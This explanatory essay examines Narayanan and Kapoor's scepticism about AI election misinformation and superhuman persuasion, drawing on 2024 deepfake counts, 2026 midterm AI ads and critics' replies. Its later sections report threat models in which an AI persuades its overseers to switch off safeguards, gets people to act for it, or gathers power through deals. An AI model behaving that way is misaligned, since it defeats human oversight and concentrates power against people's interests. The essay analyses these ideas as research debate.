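# Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's skepticism about AI manipulation and election harms

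## Who Narayanan and Kapoor are and what they claim

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who write for a general audience about what artificial intelligence can and cannot do. Since 2023 they have argued that AI has not changed political misinformation much. In 2025 they also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their self-interest.

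Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, where he directs the Center for Information Technology Policy. His Princeton biography also lists a project on how companies collect personal data, and early work showing that machine learning reflects cultural stereotypes. Kapoor completed his doctorate at Princeton. His Princeton biography describes him as an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a founder of STABL, a research non-profit that works on how societies can adapt to advanced AI.

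### The writings, 2023 to 2025

In early 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a large language model (LLM), which is software that learns from huge amounts of text and produces text. About a week later someone leaked it, and many experts expected a surge in scams and disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. They pointed out that models only slightly less capable had been available for years, and said they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They acknowledged that they could be wrong, but said people should rethink the risk if reports of misuse stayed absent over the next few months. But in a note on further reading, they wrote that the ability to hold a personalised conversation was "probably the biggest threat from LLMs" for both disinformation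 and fraud.

That June, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* that the hard part of a disinformation campaign is distributing falsehoods, and that AI does not make distribution cheaper. Their newsletter summary, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, put the point as "a cost reduction, not new capabilities".

Princeton University Press published Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. Kapoor's CV describes it as a book on what AI can and can't do. That December, they published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, in which they checked their earlier predictions against a database of AI use in the 2024 elections.

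The prediction about persuasion comes from a later and more ambitious essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight Institute published on April 15, 2025. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor set out the normal technology view, which holds that AI is a powerful tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that its effects arrive through slow adoption, and that people can keep it under control. The essay drew far more attention than they expected. In September 2025 they named their newsletter after it, replacing the old name, which was also AI Snake Oil. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that the new name reflected a shift in focus from AI's present-day and near-term effects to the medium term. A book titled *AI as Normal Technology* is due in 2027.

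### What the terms mean

Narayanan and Kapoor use "misinformation" to mean outright false information. One example from 2024 is a video with hired actors that falsely accused Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for US president, of involvement in a hit-and-run. The term doesn't cover slanted framing, such as a campaign citing only the one true crime statistic that flatters its candidate, even though this may mislead voters. This definition matters for everything they say about elections, because it excludes one-sided arguments that a chatbot makes using accurate facts.

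A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received a recorded call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI. In India, an editor used jump cuts to remove the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that Gandhi appeared to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi.

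Deepfakes are not always misinformation. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out his typed messages at meetings with voters.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or dishonest. A canvasser who talks a resident into supporting a new bus line has persuaded her. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, as when a scammer imitates a daughter's voice to get a ransom from her parents. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Under the first definition, manipulation is one way of persuading, so measuring how far an AI moved people's opinions does not by itself show whether it did so fairly.

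### Two fears

The election claim addresses a fear that peaked in January 2024. In September 2023, the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, surveyed over 1,400 experts, policy-makers and industry leaders. Its *Global Risks 2024* (2024) reported that they ranked misinformation and disinformation as the biggest risk of the next two years. An accompanying article, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), linked this risk to the almost three billion people due to vote in that period and to AI tools for making deepfake videos, cloned voices and counterfeit websites. The Forum also warned that disrupted elections could set off civil unrest, and that falsehoods would deepen distrust of media and government and harden existing divisions.

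A ranking of this kind records what well-placed people worry about. It does not measure how fakes affect voters, and the respondents answered before the elections in question. But the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* still ranks misinformation and disinformation second on its two-year outlook.

The persuasion prediction responds to a different fear, that highly persuasive AI could lead people to give up control of their own future. Burtell and Woodside (2023) described an early version of this fear in *Artificial Influence*. They argued that a machine might out-persuade a person because it can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, does not tire, has no reputation to protect, and can draw on its conversations with everybody else. If such systems became more persuasive than 99% of humans and spread without regulation, machines would hold most of society's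 persuasive power, and either the few people who run them or the systems' own incentives would come to shape what people believe. A company's AI might, for instance, nudge its users towards beliefs that make them more predictable and profitable customers.

In this account, control erodes because the people who are supposed to exercise it have had their minds changed, so no machine has to seize it. Burtell and Woodside wrote about what "could" happen, and they also listed reasons AI might be less persuasive than people: it has no body or first-hand experience, many people distrust new technology, and social pressure to conform may not operate in a private chat with a machine.

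The best-known phrase for the idea comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it overtook people in general intelligence, and that this might have "very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). His one-sentence post offered no argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) explains how persuasion could lead to control: an AI that cannot yet do things in the world by itself could talk people into doing them on its behalf. By October 2025, Altman had become more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover (Conversations with Tyler, 2025, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*).

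### Two claims

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about elections describes what has happened so far. In the December 2024 essay, they wrote that AI makes it possible to fabricate false content, but that this has "not fundamentally changed the landscape of political misinformation". Their evidence comes from one year's elections and concerns outright falsehoods about politics. They also asked whether better technology and more skilled operators would change the picture. They did not think so, because in their view the demand for agreeable falsehoods matters more than the supply. In the September 2025 guide they went further, naming AI "being used to manipulate elections" among the widely predicted risks that had not materialised. This passing remark is broader than the 2024 claim, because AI can manipulate voters without telling them anything false.

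In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that the outcomes of such attempts are partly random, and that skilled humans already come close to the best result anyone could get.

The prediction's wording makes it hard to refute. It compares AI with trained humans, so an AI that beats ordinary members of the public would not refute it. The person being persuaded must also sacrifice something, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that changing a stated opinion or giving a £20 bonus to charity is enough. They also admitted they were unsure how much to allow for humans' limited patience. This gap matters because Burtell and Woodside count tirelessness among the main advantages of machines. If an AI talked someone into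 ruin simply by carrying on for longer than any human would, it would be unclear whether the prediction, as written, had failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep AI under control by ordinary means such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what each system can access. They wrote that this is easier, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". Their forecast about persuasion matters a good deal because a system that can talk its overseers into switching off the safeguards is a problem for all of these methods.

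Either claim could be true and the other false. If an AI could talk people out of their savings better than any human fraudster, the self-interest prediction would be wrong, but elections might go on much as before, because voters would first have to listen to it. An AI can be highly persuasive in conversation and still have little political effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) found that one openly persuasive AI conversation moved opinion on an economic policy by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, while eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in its arguments whenever the topic came up moved it by 1 point.

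If an AI no more persuasive than an average phone-bank worker made ten million calls giving the wrong date for an election, the people who believed it would be misled about a fact, but they would not have agreed to act against their own interest. If enough of them stayed home to change the result, AI would have altered political misinformation through the volume of calls, without contradicting the prediction about persuasion.

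The claims also differ in how later events could affect them. If a deepfake decided an election in 2028, that would not change what happened in 2024, but it would show that the 2024 finding is not a general rule. The prediction has no end date, so a good record so far can support it only provisionally.

### What they do not deny

Narayanan and Kapoor treat non-consensual intimate imagery as one of the main malicious uses of generative AI. In the June 2023 essay, they cited 2019 figures showing that pornography made up 96% of the deepfakes people shared online, and that women were more than 90% of those targeted. In this area they accept that AI brought new capabilities as well as lower costs, since a personal laptop can now produce video fakes that used to be prohibitively expensive. They judged the existing defences inadequate.

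They say the same of scams with cloned voices. An employee sent 220,000 euros to a foreign account because he thought his boss had authorised it, and an elderly Canadian couple paid 21,000 Canadian dollars to a caller they took for their son. Such a scam can do harm without a mass audience, so the distribution argument is no reason to worry less about it. These victims acted against their own interests, but only because they were wrong about who was calling. The wording of the self-interest prediction leaves open whether it covers this kind of deception.

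Narayanan and Kapoor make two further concessions that are closer to politics. The first is the "liar's dividend", which means that a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI-generated because everybody knows deepfakes exist. The second is that chatbots often give wrong answers to questions about elections. Late in the 2024 US campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering such questions, but Perplexity did not. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the liar's dividend as a separate problem and chatbot errors as an unintentional flaw of the technology. Those distinctions are reasonable, but a false denial and a wrong polling date are both outright false information about politics, and AI contributes to each. The claim that AI has changed little is therefore safest if limited to deliberate fakes.

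In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, though they expect gains in persuasion and forecasting to run into a limit. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI quickly becoming superintelligent. The two groups agreed that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet and that nobody has yet solved the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that in the long run AI could automate most cognitive tasks. In a footnote to the September 2025 guide, they acknowledged that their "whole thesis might be wrong", which they consider more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

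## What their count of 78 election deepfakes found, and the elections since

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence about elections comes from a public database that WIRED magazine kept during 2024. It listed known cases worldwide in which someone used AI to make political content around an election. For their December 2024 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor judged whether the maker of the content in each of the 78 cases meant to deceive. For the deceptive cases, they then estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

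### Intent and cost

They treated a case as deceptive if, for example, someone had used AI to show a candidate saying something the candidate never said. They classed parodies, wrong answers from chatbots and a candidate's open use of AI to translate a speech as non-deceptive. Of the 78 cases, 39 were non-deceptive. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used fake videos of politicians. Without those four, 39 of 74 cases, or 53%, were non-deceptive. Narayanan and Kapoor first wrote in the essay's introduction that most AI use was not deceptive, and later published a correction that gave both figures.

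The most common non-deceptive use was campaigning. In 19 of the 22 campaigning cases, the candidate or supporter seemed to want better campaign material rather than to mislead anyone. Some uses arguably helped voters. Journalists in Venezuela used AI-generated presenters to report on the government without facing retribution, and a local news outlet in Arizona made deepfakes to show its audience how easy they are to make.

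Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that, in each of the deceptive cases, hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also found that one video WIRED had listed as AI-generated actually used a hired actor. The video supports their view that fakers can do without AI, though it also means the database had at least one wrong entry.

One of their examples is a post in which Donald Trump shared pictures, most of them AI-generated, of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, suggesting that many fans of the singer Taylor Swift supported him. A campaign could have created the same impression without AI by handing out T-shirts at a rally and photographing the people who put them on. Two of the pictures did show a real Trump supporter who likes Swift.

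### Cheap fakes and the Biden robocall

Most fakes in 2024 were cheap fakes, as one would expect if fakers don't need AI. The News Literacy Project, an American education non-profit, collected known misinformation about the US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. An Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were over 20 times as common as deepfakes.

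These ratios cover only what fact-checkers noticed, and a good deepfake is harder to notice than an old clip with a false caption. But this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. For deepfakes to have been as common as cheap fakes in Bangladesh, fact-checkers would have had to miss about 95% of the deepfakes while catching every cheap fake.

The cloned Biden call in New Hampshire is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because it was a clear attempt to stop people from voting. They point out that rules against such calls existed long before voice cloning, and that the US communications regulator fined the perpetrator $6 million. They also argue that a human impersonator could have made the call, since every listener heard the same recording. Finally, they consider its effect unclear, because it depended on voters believing that the president was personally calling to ask them to stay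 home.

The last point is the weakest. Campaigns often send out recorded messages from well-known politicians, so a voter could have taken the clone for a genuine recording without believing Biden was on the line. The comparison with an impersonator's price of a few hundred dollars also leaves out the risk of having to find someone who will join an illegal scheme and keep quiet about it.

### Distribution and demand

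Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why cheaper fakes should make little difference. The first is that a falsehood has no political effect until people see it, so whoever makes one must still build an audience, buy advertising or run fake accounts that the platforms fail to remove. Trump's pictures, for example, spread because Trump posted them. AI does little to lower the cost of reaching people. If an operator spends $500 on a fake video and $50,000 on getting people to watch it, using AI to make the video for free saves about 1%.

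The other reason is demand. People look for information that fits their beliefs and are less sceptical of it. Successful misinformation therefore mostly reaches people who agree with its message, some of whom pass it on knowing it is false. Opponents are very hard to convince, however good the fake is, so extra falsehoods compete for the attention of the same small group of partisans. This would explain why even crude material works, including video game footage presented as real events.

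Narayanan and Kapoor say that the demand argument may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where the main parties can reach voters about equally well and partisans already have all the falsehoods they want. The argument also fits some falsehoods better than others. The Biden call relied on listeners trusting Biden, whether or not they already thought voting was pointless. A false polling date works the same way. A lie that spreads only among one party's supporters can still matter if it gets them to vote, donate or reject the result.

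### Weaknesses of the study

Seventy-eight cases is surprisingly few for a year of elections around the world. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and say that either the problem was small or the database is missing many cases. They point to a second list, from the German Marshall Fund, which has 133 entries but starts in September 2023. That is somewhat reassuring, but both lists include only cases where somebody spotted the AI and reported it. They would miss any fake that fooled everybody, and AI-written text is much harder to spot than a cloned voice.

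Intent is also a matter of judgment. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of many human rights abuses, used AI-generated cartoons of himself to look likeable and won the presidency. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as ordinary propaganda that a campaign could have produced cheaply without AI. They may be right, but the cartoons don't count as misinformation under the definition, even though they could have misled more voters than all the false videos in the database.

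A bigger problem is that the study counts cases without recording whether they changed anyone's vote. A video with fifty million viewers counts the same as one with fifty. Half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, but that would be little comfort if one of the others had swung an election. Narayanan and Kapoor did look at impact more informally, and wrote that AI misinformation had much less effect than feared in every country they knew of.

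The cost estimates cover only media that somebody makes once and sends to everyone, not conversations. A million ten-minute conversations would take people about 167,000 hours, which at $15 an hour comes to $2.5 million. AI could do the same work for far less, so the argument that fakers could manage cheaply without AI doesn't hold for conversations. This doesn't affect the finding about 2024, when the recorded cases were mostly pictures, audio and video, but it weakens the forecast that better tools will change little.

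Narayanan and Kapoor support that forecast with a history of false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI held back its most capable GPT-2 models partly for fear of misinformation, and the release of LLaMA brought similar fears in 2023. In 1912, worry about retouched photographs led to a US bill that would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent. This record is a good reason to be sceptical of the next alarm, but none of those technologies could hold a conversation with a voter as well as current AI models can.

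### A rival explanation

Other researchers agree that there were few deceptive deepfakes in 2024 but disagree about why. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, which both held national elections in 2024. In Taiwan they spoke to people who fight propaganda, such as fact-checkers and officials. In India they also spoke to people who make political content, including consultants and influencers.

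The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade and had little interest in deceiving. Many made their use of AI obvious, with a label or a cartoonish style, because an undisclosed fake could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. Much of the material praised a candidate. Daepp and colleagues conclude that legal, reputational and social limits held deepfakes back. They contrast this with explanations based on quality, cost and distribution, which they attribute to Kapoor and Narayanan, among others. That description is slightly unfair to Kapoor and Narayanan, because their argument about demand concerns people and has little to do with technology.

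The interviews are good evidence of how creators describe their own choices, but a consultant talking to a researcher has good reason to sound law-abiding. The sample was not random, and the Taiwanese part included no creators. Their account has some support from the US, where sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns around the 2024 election, as PolitiFact reported. If those laws worked, the alarm about deepfakes may partly explain why so few appeared.

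If distribution and demand limit deepfakes, it shouldn't matter much whether campaigns feel free to use them, but if the limit is fear of the consequences, a party that stops being afraid will use them on a large scale. Foreign operators have little to fear because they don't answer to local courts or voters. Daepp and colleagues worry most about these operators, because AI helps them work in many languages and reword the same message so that neither people nor software recognise it as a copy.

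### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns became less restrained after 2024, as the Social Science Research Council had warned before the midterms that they might. In March 2026 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an AI-generated video in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, appeared to call radicalised white men the country's greatest terrorist threat. Talarico had written such posts years earlier but never filmed the video. According to Reuters (2026), the words "AI-generated" appeared in a corner in type that was easy to miss. The case shows how hard it is to judge intent, because the video was fabricated but labelled, and its words were mostly Talarico's.

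The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, keeps the best running count of ads made or enhanced with AI. By May it had found 33, with about $20 million spent on them. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September, and Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported 220 ads and $137 million by October. The group finds these ads through labels, news reports and its own staff's checks, and says it certainly misses some.

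After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) summarised an article from the journalism institute Poynter that put campaign spending on promoting AI-generated ads at $187 million. This was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that the 2024 figure was only about $60,000. The new total was still under 3% of all political ad spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026).

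This growth fits Daepp and colleagues' account better than it fits the distribution argument. In 2024 the parties already had money for advertising and AI tools were already cheap, yet they spent almost nothing on AI ads. But the tools also improved over the next two years, so a change in attitudes can't explain all of the growth. AI ads also still carried a reputational risk. In October 2026 Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quoted a Washington Post report that Democrats were avoiding AI ads and citing the Republican ones as proof that Republicans don't care about the truth.

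This spending isn't a measure of misinformation, since it includes ads that used AI only to improve their pictures. It also didn't clearly win votes. The title of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, states its conclusion. Javaid also noted that Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won. That shows only that the fakes didn't lose Talarico the election, since they may still have lost some votes. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI.

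The ads may have had weak results because they appeal to people who are already convinced. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that AI videos for a mayoral candidate named Pratt spread mainly among influencers who already liked him. The videos may have helped him raise money and gain followers, but those don't decide a mayoral race. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about demand, though the explanation of Pratt's videos is one observer's guess about one campaign.

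Some warnings are harder to check against the vote totals, because voters could become much more confused without either party gaining from it. In June an expert told PolitiFact that voters would find it harder to separate truth from fiction. In September Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worried voters would start to doubt genuine material too.

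### The polling miss

Tadepalli makes the most ambitious attempt to infer from the election results whether AI messaging had an effect. He argues that if it had worked, there should have been a late swing towards the party that used it most, and the polls would have partly missed that swing. Republicans spent about 90% of the money that went to AI ads, so they should have beaten their polls. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, a figure he takes from the Washington Post.

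His 90% figure is a little uncertain. Deck reports it as the share of ads from Republican-affiliated groups, while Tadepalli reports it as the share of spending. In September the Wesleyan figures were 80% of the ads and 83% of the spending. Republicans made most of the ads by any of these figures, so the difference doesn't affect the argument.

A polling miss can only reveal persuasion that happened after the polls were taken. About $137 million of the $187 million (73%) had been spent by mid-October, and later polls would already have reflected any effect of those ads. Polls also miss for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as one party's supporters being less willing to answer or more likely to turn out than expected. A four-point error in one direction could easily hide a half-point gain in the other. Half a point would have been an impressive result for AI ads, which made up under 3%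 of all advertising.

Republicans might also have lost by more without the ads. Comparing races that saw many AI ads with similar races that saw few would be more informative, as would having campaigns show the ads only in randomly chosen areas. Tadepalli's evidence does count against an effect large enough to overwhelm everything else in the election, which some people feared AI would have.

### Campaign chatbots

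Chatbots that text with voters are closer to what people fear from AI persuasion, because each voter gets their own conversation. A few candidates tried them in 2024, and many more did in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who used chatbots despite being "personally pretty against AI" because he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

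Few voters wrote back. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, writes that one campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. The makers of these systems report similar or somewhat higher reply rates. CMOtech gives a vendor's figure of 2% for nearly 71,000 texts, which led to 115 donations. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Marty Santalucia of the texting firm Vector Political said 5–10% of people respond. But he also said 2.5 million texts had produced 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1%. Perhaps he counts a single reply as a response but not as a conversation.

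Tadepalli adds that 10–20% of those who replied stayed for an hour or more. Santalucia gave NPR the same range for people who exchanged ten or more texts, which might take five minutes, and said separately that some people talk for hours. Even if Tadepalli's figure is right, a campaign that texts a million people would have a long conversation with only 1,700 to 3,400 of them. If one in ten of those changed their vote, the campaign would gain a few hundred votes.

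Tadepalli concludes that chatbots didn't work even in the medium that should suit them best, but the figures support a narrower claim. A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only after the voter answers. The reply rate therefore measures how people react to an unwanted campaign text, not how well the AI argues once they reply.

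The numbers are strong evidence for the distribution argument, though. AI made the conversations cheap, but voters still didn't want them. One Democratic technologist told NPR that AI is a poor way to "rescue channels that people already hate". The argument doesn't apply in the same way to people who choose to ask a chatbot about politics, because nobody has to win their attention first.

### Covert influence operations

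Foreign governments have fewer scruples than American campaigns, and since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, the first report covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation reaches real audiences. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. He also mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, uncovered a network of hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chip-maker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

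The distribution argument predicts these failures, since the operators could produce as much text as they liked but had no audience. But OpenAI can report only on operations that use its own models and that it catches. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private computers, and an operation that did so would not appear in OpenAI's reports. Likewise, the accounts that look like bots to Tadepalli are the ones that failed to pass as people. If AI helps propagandists mainly by making their work harder to detect, as Daepp and colleagues suggest, the operations that are discovered will tend to be the least competent ones.

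## Why they expect AI persuasion to hit a limit, and how critics reply

The weak results of AI messaging so far don't show that AI will stay a weak persuader, so Narayanan and Kapoor need another reason to expect a limit. They gave one in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. The argument is only a few paragraphs long. They said they wanted the essay to state a worldview rather than defend a proposition, so the argument leaves out several steps.

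### The argument

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can sensibly rank people, animals and machines on a single scale of intelligence. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's environment, because they think that is what matters for safety. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI and people who have AI to help them.

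Loss of control then requires capable AI systems to gain a lot of power and use it against people. Those who fear superintelligence mostly try to prevent such use by training AI to act in line with what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power in the first place.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could leave people far behind at tasks where a human weakness matters a great deal, and the main weakness they name is speed. In chess, for example, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. They believe few real-world tasks are like this. In those that are, such as running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the parts that require speed, and people stay in charge of the whole system.

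In many other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect high irreducible error, which no skill can remove because the outcome is partly random. If the favourite in a close election has a 60% chance of winning, given everything anyone could know beforehand, the best possible forecaster will still pick the wrong winner in 40% of such elections. A forecaster who is wrong 42% of the time can therefore improve by only two percentage points. Persuasion would be similar if a person's decision to hand over their savings depended on things the persuader can't know or change, such as whether a sister phones that afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained humans are already near the limit in both forecasting and persuasion, particularly if they work in teams and have simple automated tools. They therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better.

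The step from forecasting to persuasion is the weakest in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They didn't measure how often trained humans get people to act against their own interest, or estimate how often anybody could. Unlike someone forecasting an election, a persuader can also choose whom to approach, wait for a better moment and try again. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty would be 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who has refused ten times may stop listening. But even if one conversation can achieve only a little, a patient persuader might achieve much more over many.

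### The £20 bonus

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize self-interest because they think people misread the existing tests of AI persuasion. Their example is the 2024 study *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which measured how well language models could persuade people. In some of the tests, participants talked to a model and then said whether they believed a claim, so they had nothing to lose by being persuaded. In others they stood to lose little, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity, and people often give to charity without any pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these tests don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. They credit the researchers with saying that the study was not a "social science experiment" and was only meant to gauge what the models could do. But in that case, they argue, it isn't clear that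 the results are relevant to safety.

The objection is fair, but it would apply to almost any experiment an ethics committee would approve. Researchers can't try to talk volunteers out of their life savings. If only high stakes count, laboratory results can hardly refute the prediction and can't support it either. The best evidence would have to come from cases of real harm, such as a comparison of how much human and AI fraudsters take from their victims.

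### What would prove them wrong

Whether fraud counts depends on what "against their own self-interest" means. In one sense, the Canadian couple who paid a caller they believed was their son plainly acted against their interest. If that is the relevant sense, the prediction is fairly easy to test, because it would be false if AI callers regularly got more money out of people than experienced fraudsters do.

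But the couple wanted to help their son, and given what they believed, paying was the right thing to do. Someone could therefore say that people act against their interest only when they knowingly accept harm to themselves, for example by giving a stranger their savings while knowing they will get nothing back. Human persuaders almost never manage that, so on this reading an AI would have to do something nearly unheard of to refute the prediction. The prediction would also offer little comfort, since a dangerous AI could still lie to people.

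Narayanan and Kapoor probably had something closer to the first reading in mind. They complained that the participants' sacrifice was small and that people often make it willingly, not that anyone had misled the participants. Their remark about charity raises another difficulty, though. A person who gives £20 to a cause she cares about is poorer but has got something she wanted. If her interest includes everything she wants, an AI that changes what she wants can get her to do almost anything without her acting against her interest. By the same standard, a convert who gladly signs over her house to a cult isn't acting against hers. To say that she is, one has to judge her decision by what she wanted before she met the persuader.

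"Meaningfully" is just as vague. If trained fraudsters succeeded with two people in a hundred and an AI succeeded with three, the AI's success rate would be one percentage point higher, or 50% higher in relative terms. Over a million calls, it would defraud 10,000 more people. Narayanan and Kapoor also write of tasks where AI can "blow past human performance", as it does in chess, which sounds like a much higher bar than doing meaningfully better. Chess suggests a useful test of whether a skilled human working with an AI persuades more people than the AI does alone. If the human adds nothing, persuasion has become like chess. However, the prediction allows the humans "simple automated tools", and if those include chatbots, the comparison is between an AI alone and a person using an AI.

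Being cheaper than a human probably doesn't count as doing better on any reading, because the argument about irreducible error is about skill.

### Why would the limit be at the human level?

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group agrees that some error is irreducible in some tasks, but sees no reason to think humans are already close to the limit. It argues that there is no single "human level" at anything. The best performer in a village of 100 will usually lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Someone who had only seen their own village would not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. The group compares assuming that the current champion has reached the limit to seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles per hour and deciding that this must be the speed of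 light.

The group supports this with the history of forecasting. It suggests that, in 1980, Narayanan and Kapoor would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified a few "superforecasters" who did better, and later teams and weighting methods did better still. The group adds that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded people for forecasting as accurately as possible.

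This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the limit must be at the level of today's best humans. But it doesn't show how far above them the limit is, and the AI Futures Project concedes that the room for improvement in forecasting "may not be very much". The project also describes how forecasting has improved, but no similar improvement in persuasion. Jobs and Reagan were extraordinary persuaders, but it isn't obvious that people who bought a phone or voted for a president acted against their own interest. The reply therefore doesn't refute the self-interest prediction, which remains unproven.

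The two sides also disagree more broadly about how AI will progress. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems would make today's judgements about what AI can't do irrelevant. Readers who accept that forecast will find a limit on persuasion hard to believe, while others will want direct evidence that it's possible to persuade people more effectively than today's persuaders do.

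### Deals that serve both sides

Another reply is that the prediction doesn't matter even if it is correct. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI very good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the other person could be far more persuasive than any human without deceiving anyone. Binder treats this as a lower bound on the AI's persuasiveness, since it might also be able to manipulate people.

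Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson's time as Democratic leader in the US Senate. The job carried little formal authority, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Johnson worked out what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. Senators got committees they preferred and knew they had Johnson to thank, and he gained great power even though many of them disliked and distrusted him. Binder thinks an AI could do this on a much larger scale, because it could keep track of many more people and search through more possible trades. Each success would bring it more information and make people more willing to turn to it.

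The danger is that each person can gain by accepting a deal even though everyone ends up worse off if all accept. Suppose the same AI offers each of 100 people help worth $1,000, and each deal gives it a little more power, at a cost of $20 to each of the 100. If everyone accepts, each person gains $1,000 and loses $2,000. But anyone who refuses alone gives up $1,000 to save $20, so each person has good reason to accept, and the AI becomes more powerful than any of them wanted.

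This gets around the self-interest prediction completely, but it relies on the AI being in a position like Johnson's. Senators couldn't easily go to another Democratic leader, whereas a person who dislikes one AI's terms might try another. Binder accepts that competition could limit how much any one AI gains, but worries that a small lead would grow as the better dealmaker used its money and influence to find still better deals. Narayanan and Kapoor might see this as a problem of concentrated power more than of persuasion. They already treat concentrated power as a serious risk and want to prevent it through decentralisation, but a limit on persuading people to harm themselves would not stop it.

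### Persuasion as a route to takeover

*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, gives persuasion a more central role. Linch argues that AI could soon far surpass the best humans at manipulation and social influence, and that this ability is key to many of the earliest and most probable ways AI could take over. This fits the reasoning Tadepalli described, in which an AI that can't yet do much in the world gets people to act for it. Binder thanks Linch for discussions that inspired his post, so their views are not independent.

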